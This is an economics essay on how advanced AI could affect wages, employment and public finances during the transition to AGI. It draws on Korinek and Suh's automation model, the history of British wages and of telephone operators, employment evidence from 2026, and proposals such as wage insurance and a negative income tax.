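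Prices would still matter even if machines made most things almost free. Thompson asks why anyone would mind not owning robots if they already had everything they wanted. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows why cheap goods might not be enough. Suppose a household has £100 and spends £80 on machine-made goods and £20 on renting land. The goods become 90% cheaper, and the household buys five times as many, so it spends £40 on them. If every household does the same and the amount of land is fixed, they bid rents up until each pays £60 for the land it rented before. Households that own land get the rent back as landlords, but tenants do not. If households instead bought ten times as many goods, they would still spend £80 on them, and rents would not rise.

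AI could also change the size of firms. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained that firms exist because giving instructions to employees is often cheaper than negotiating a contract for every task. AI could make both cheaper, so firms might become enormous or break up into networks of tiny contractors. Shareholders might also lose practical control. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that shareholders already know far less about a company than its managers do, and the gap would be wider if the managers were AI systems working faster than any person could follow.

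The state could stop depending on workers even if none of this happened. Suppose a government spends a quarter of national output. If wages are 60% of output, a 42% tax on wages would raise the money. If wages fall to 5% of output, even a 100% tax on them would cover only a fifth of its spending. The government would have to tax owners or consumption, or own machines itself, and it would need its citizens' work about as little as a government funded by oil does. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that AI which replaces labour would in this way weaken society's incentives to care about people, and would also make those who already hold power more effective and harder to remove.

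## The transition as a problem separate from the end state

An economy without jobs could be comfortable for everyone if every citizen owned enough shares. But a worker who loses her job ten years before that economy arrives still has to pay rent, and a forecast about the end state is little help to her.

Suppose two equally rich countries both double their output in 20 years, and in each of them 20 out of every 100 workers lose a job to machines. In the first, one worker in 100 loses her job each year and finds another after three months. In the second, all 20 lose their jobs in the first year and take five years to find new ones. The countries end up equally rich, but for every 100 workers, the first loses a total of five years of work and the second loses 100 years.

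The path can also determine which end state a country reaches. Trammell and Ho point out that if AGI takes people's jobs, those who had few savings during the transition could be unable to support themselves afterwards. Some people would also use up their savings during the transition. For example, two workers might each own £50,000 of shares when one loses her job and sells hers to pay the rent. If share prices then rise 20-fold, the worker who kept her job and her shares will have £1 million, while the other will have gained nothing from the rise.

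Keynes expected the unemployment of 1930 to be temporary. Such a forecast can be correct even if the unemployment outlasts the careers of the people it affects. Five bad years are a setback in a 45-year working life, but 30 take up most of it.

### A race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages could change on the way to AI that can do every task people can. They divide all work into tiny tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do harder and harder tasks. Doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another, as in Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model.

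Automation has two opposite effects on wages in this model. It lets plentiful machines do more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But it also crowds workers into those remaining tasks, which makes labour less scarce. If the amount of capital is fixed, the first effect is stronger at low levels of automation and the second at high levels.

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise nearly sevenfold until machines can do about 82% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. Output rises the whole time. A forecaster who extended the wage trend when machines could do 80% of tasks would miss the fall that begins almost immediately afterwards.

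Wages stop falling when a worker earns no more than a machine. This happens once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. In the example, that share is ten elevenths. Investors can delay this point by building more machines, so Korinek and Suh describe the path of wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

Their simulations use an elasticity of substitution of one half between tasks. While labour is still scarce, output *Y* is then given by

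1/*Y* = *Φ*<sup>2</sup>/(*AK*) + (1 − *Φ*)<sup>2</sup>/(*AL*)

where *Φ* is the share of tasks machines can do and *A* is the level of technology. At the start, machines can do 61% of tasks and labour gets 66% of income. The formula and these starting values imply the following figures.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital does not grow (start = 100) | Capital needed to keep the wage at 100 (start = 1) |
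|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 1 |
| 70% | 83 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 44 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 36 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 36 | 36 |
| 100% | 36 | No amount is enough |

Investors can therefore keep pace with automation easily at first, but it becomes very hard later. They need only a fifth more capital when the automated share of tasks rises from 61% to 70%, but ten times as much when it rises from 90% to 99%. Once the last task is automated, no amount of capital helps, because machines can replace a worker in anything she does.

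The outcome depends on how many very hard tasks there are. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. They take the dates for the two AGI scenarios from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise indefinitely, by about 2% a year |
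| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but some very hard ones remain | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

The two AGI scenarios have the same end state, with wages flat at a low level and output eventually growing by 18% a year. But someone who is 50 at the start could get most of the way to retirement before her pay collapsed in the baseline scenario, whereas in the aggressive one it would collapse when she was about 53. In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages recover, as Keynes would have expected, but only after roughly six years.

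If some tasks always remain for humans, wages depend on how quickly the others are automated, and faster automation helps workers only up to a point. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run when machines do nearly everything. Wages also grow by 18% a year if the tasks left to humans shrink by 9% a year, but by only 6% if they shrink by 15%. If they shrink by more than 18% a year, wages collapse.

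Nobody knows whether machines will eventually be able to do every task that people can. Korinek and Suh suggest that they might, because the human brain has finite computing capacity. But a society could decide to reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, and enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. A scarce input such as minerals would push wages down. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that receive a tenth of income to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25.

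Restrepo proved that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI, but in Korinek and Suh's scenario they fall by almost two thirds. Their result differs because workers use equipment that other people own. The owners rent it out cheaply while it can't run without workers. Once it can do all the work alone, the rent more than triples and workers can't afford to keep working as they did.

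The speed of the collapse is less certain than the mechanism. The model assumes that a machine is exactly as productive as a worker at every task it can do, and that firms automate a task as soon as they profitably can. It also has no unemployment, because displaced workers move to other tasks at once. Real employers seldom cut pay by two thirds, so many people would probably lose their jobs instead.

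### British wages from 1780 to 1900

Capital has been slow to catch up before. The economic historian Robert Allen named the early decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Allen estimated that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

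Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew 2.8-fold and wages 2.5-fold, so it is reasonable to conclude that workers shared in the gains over the full period. But a weaver born in 1780 who died at 60 would have lived her entire life during the pause. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) put the stagnation at 40 years and expect the economic risks of AGI to make it "look mild in comparison".

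Allen's explanation resembles Korinek and Suh's race. On this account, new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits rose and wages lagged. Workers resented the high profits, but factory owners saved and invested much of them, and after some decades this investment had built up enough capital for wages to grow along with output.

Population growth and war also contributed to the pause. The population of England more than doubled in those 60 years, and Britain spent over 20 of them at war with France. Gregory Clark's estimates show a larger rise in wages than the estimates Allen uses. The pause is therefore better evidence of how long wages can lag behind output than of how much damage a particular technology does.

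### What happened to telephone operators

National averages can't show what happened to the people whose jobs machines took. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied this among American telephone operators, most of them young women, who connected calls by hand. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of its network, one city at a time, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had the switches with cities that did not yet have them.

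After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Yet young women who entered the labour market later were as likely to have a job as those who entered before the switch, because secretarial work and services such as restaurants grew enough to replace the lost jobs. But women who were already operators were more likely ten years later than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

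Youth employment figures for one of these cities would have shown no lasting harm, because the new entrants had work and the former operators were no longer young. Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow individual women from one census to the next to find the former operators' losses.

The later entrants did well because other jobs still needed people. A machine that connected calls could not take dictation or wait at tables, but AI that could replace a telephone operator today might also do much of a secretary's work. The study is therefore good evidence of which workers automation harms, but weaker evidence that the next generation will avoid that harm.

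### The messy middle

On Patel's podcast, Imas used the operators to illustrate what the policy researcher Molly Kinder calls the "messy middle", in which AI slowly displaces people, who move into lower-paid work instead of becoming unemployed in large numbers. Imas thinks this could be one of the worst outcomes because gradual job losses might never push governments to respond as they would to a sudden rise in unemployment. If unemployment quickly rose by two or three percentage points, they would treat it as an emergency, and the Covid pandemic showed how fast they can spend money in one.

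Suppose 800,000 people in a workforce of 160 million lose their jobs to AI each year, and each takes six months to find another. This adds only 400,000 people to the unemployed at any one time, which raises the unemployment rate by a quarter of a percentage point. But after ten years, eight million people, or one worker in 20, have lost a job. If their new jobs pay a fifth less, total wages are only 1% lower than they would have been. That loss is hard to see in the national figures, although it is severe for those workers.

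The losses might not arrive so evenly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of recessions. If a decade contained one recession and 90% of the eight million losses fell in that recession's first year, unemployment could jump by as much as 4.5 percentage points. Governments would probably respond, but they might treat it as an ordinary recession and withdraw support when output recovered, even though the jobs were not coming back.

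Trammell doubts that AI could destroy very many jobs without also making the economy grow fast. He told Patel that this could happen only in "a pretty narrow window", in which AI was good enough to replace people but only slightly cheaper than they were. If a programmer costs £60,000 a year and AI does her work for £57,000, her employer saves £3,000, which is far too little to compensate her. If the AI costs £3,000, the employer saves £57,000, which would cover nearly all her pay.

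The fall in the price of AI supports his argument. Epoch AI estimates that the price falls 13-fold each year, so computing that costs £57,000 would cost about £4,400 after one year. The window would last longer if much of the cost were pay for people checking the AI's work, because their pay doesn't fall 13-fold. Patel adds that AI capable of replacing every programmer could probably replace accountants and analysts too, so the savings would be spread over much of the economy.

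*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), also fits Trammell's view. Unlike the 2024 model, it includes the time displaced workers spend looking for jobs in other occupations. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. But output also grows by 15% a year. Labour's share of output falls from 60% to 45%, so output has to grow by a third to restore total wages, which takes about two years.

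Their middle scenario looks more like Kinder's. Output rises 8% by 2030 and employment in cognitive work falls 4%. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed American adults, the median answers matched this scenario.

Even if Trammell is right that there would be enough money to compensate people, a government would still have to collect it and decide who should get it. Patel doubts that voters would support paying $200,000 a year to a laid-off software engineer when most workers earn far less. It is also hard to prove that a particular person lost her job because of AI. And the messy middle can happen without mass job losses, so Trammell's argument mostly doesn't address the slow version of it.

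### Evidence from 2026

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll records of millions of American workers. The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no widespread job loss. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

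The 19% gap is measured relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of these young people have lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 130, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones had still grown from 100 to about 105. The gap has come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their work.

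The gap has also widened, from about 15% in July 2025 on the same measure (冷眸, 2026, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*). In the November 2025 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a 16% relative decline after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. According to 冷眸, results adjusted this way are now more sensitive to how the researchers set up the analysis.

The researchers rule out several other explanations for the gap, which remains when they exclude technology firms or control for remote work or occupations' exposure to rising interest rates. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of it began before generative AI. It is also larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

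*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), a study of government survey data, seems to conflict with this. Unemployment among recent American graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure shows no significant rise either.

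Both studies could be right because they measure different things. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead widens the gap between occupations without adding to unemployment. That would resemble what happened to the telephone operators and what Kinder fears. Alternatively, the payroll sample may exaggerate the gap, or the survey may include too few recent graduates to detect a small effect.

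Employers' announcements are worse evidence than either study. Imas worries that firms may lay people off to avoid looking slow to adopt AI, even if the layoffs hurt the firms themselves. Other firms might have cut the same jobs anyway and blame AI because it sounds better than weak sales.

Imas's model with Koh and Legg predicts that AI will affect wages before employment, but the Stanford researchers find changes in employment and not in basic pay. A likely reason is that pay adjusts freely in the model, while real employers find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut salaries. Pay might still fall in a way the payroll study doesn't measure, such as when a graduate takes a lower-paid job in a café.

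### Vinge's warning signs

In his 1998 reply to his critics, Vinge listed symptoms that would suggest a singularity was coming. One was persistent technological unemployment, as distinct from jobs moving to new sectors. Another was an end to crippling shortages of scientists and engineers at the best research organisations. A third was people starting to build large software systems by methods closer to biology than to conventional engineering, and accepting that they could not predict exactly what the systems would do.

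The sign about software has largely appeared, since developers train today's AI models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. Persistent technological unemployment has not appeared. The evidence from 2026 covers one age group in some occupations, and it mostly shows changes in where people work, a kind of change Vinge excluded.

Vinge's test would be slow to give a warning. Unemployment has to last, perhaps for several years, before anyone can call it persistent, and in Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario wages collapse after about three years. Unemployment figures also leave out people who have taken worse jobs or given up looking. A government that waited for Vinge's sign could go through the whole transition without seeing it. It would learn more by following displaced workers' earnings for several years, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with telephone operators.

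### Policies for more than one future

A government has to choose policies before it knows which of these scenarios it is in. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) therefore compares eleven economic policies partly on durability, meaning how well each would hold up across different scenarios. It also compares them on people's welfare, their democratic power, and feasibility. A policy could do well on one criterion and badly on another. Retraining, for example, is relatively easy to introduce but of little use if machines soon learn the new job as well.

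Some common proposals differ clearly in durability. Wage insurance, for example, pays a displaced worker part of the difference between her old wage and her new one.

| Policy | If job losses are brief | If people drift into worse jobs | If paid work becomes permanently scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Useful | Little help once people find work | Run out, unless they become permanent |
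| Wage insurance | Some help | Very useful | No help without a new job |
| Retraining | Useful if other jobs are growing | Useful if the new skill lasts | Little help |
| Negative income tax | Some help | Some help | Useful, if the state can fund it |
| Shares for every citizen | Little help at first | Little help at first | Useful, if the shares pay enough |

A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies under conditions from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy of choosing policies that would not look like a serious mistake in any scenario. The strategy centres on a negative income tax, and governments would introduce other measures in phases. The paper uses an automated evaluation with multiple software agents, a method with no record of success in judging policies for an economy that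 does not exist yet.

Under a negative income tax, people with low incomes receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. Suppose the state guarantees £12,000 a year and reduces the payment by 50p for every pound earned. Someone who earns £10,000 then gets £7,000, and the payment stops once earnings reach £24,000. Recipients don't have to prove that AI took their jobs. Imas told Patel that such a law provides an income floor as soon as it takes effect, whereas a fund that gives everyone capital takes time to earn returns.

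Widespread job losses would raise the cost of an income guarantee while shrinking the wages that could be taxed to fund it. Imagine 100 workers who earn £40,000 each. If five of them lose their jobs, guaranteeing each of the five £12,000 costs £60,000, which a 1.6% tax on the other workers' wages would cover. If 80 lose their jobs, the cost rises to £960,000, more than the £800,000 that the remaining workers earn in total. The guarantee would then need revenue from taxes on capital or consumption, and a government that had not prepared such a tax might have to cut the guarantee just when most people depended on it.

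Other proposals use different policies for different futures. *Resilient by Design* recommends two tiers of support for workers. The first emphasises longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance if unemployment rises only briefly, and the second emphasises an income guarantee if joblessness persists. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also moves from expanded unemployment insurance to lasting replacement of income, perhaps through a basic income or a public wealth fund, though the company is less certain about this later stage. Knowing when to switch is difficult, because a rule that waits for high unemployment would never take effect in the messy middle.

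Governments could also try to change the course of the transition. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation in an AGI scenario could bring workers large gains, but the country would give up a growing fraction of its output. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) considers steering technology towards uses that raise the incomes of the lowest earners. He concludes that this becomes less effective and less desirable as labour's role in the economy declines, so it is a policy for the transition.

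Korinek similarly distinguishes between two kinds of job. Some would survive AGI for a while because of slow adoption, unwritten know-how, customers' trust in people, or the law. Others might last because people value human connection, sport, art or religion, or because humans need to oversee AI. A licence that only people can hold might protect a notary for 15 years, which would be long enough to reach retirement if she is 55 but not if she is 25. A government that confuses the two kinds of job could train young people for work that depends on a temporary barrier.

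*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* objects to plans that AI companies offer in advance, arguing that the people affected usually extract social contracts from the powerful, and that the powerful can't grant them before the public has decided what it wants. This is a good reason to doubt that a company's plan will survive unchanged, but a weaker reason to put off planning, because workers may have less bargaining power as employers need them less.

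### Aiming for a position instead of a destination

Will MacAskill proposes a way to think about the transition without first agreeing on the end state. He uses the word "viatopia" for a society that is on course for a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Unlike a utopia, which is an end state, a viatopia is an intermediate state from which people could still choose between many futures and would probably choose well. It would have a very low risk of catastrophe, room for people with different moral views, and ways of making big decisions carefully.

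Nobody can predict the economy's end state in detail. Voters today don't know whether people will want to work in 2060, or whether shares or cash payments will protect them better, but they can avoid decisions that would be hard to reverse. For example, a government might lease land to AI companies for 20 years instead of selling it, so that people who have seen what AI does to wages can decide what to do next.

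Keeping choices open has its own problems. People who do well in the intermediate position may use their power to prolong it, as landowners have often resisted land reform. Someone also has to judge which choices are worth keeping, which requires some view of what a good future would be. A country may also be unable to wait if another is moving faster.

The proposal is also mainly about the long run. A society could keep every important choice open and still treat people badly during the transition. The 20-year lease would not help a clerk who loses her job in its first year. She would need wage insurance or a guaranteed income long before anyone decided how to use the land.
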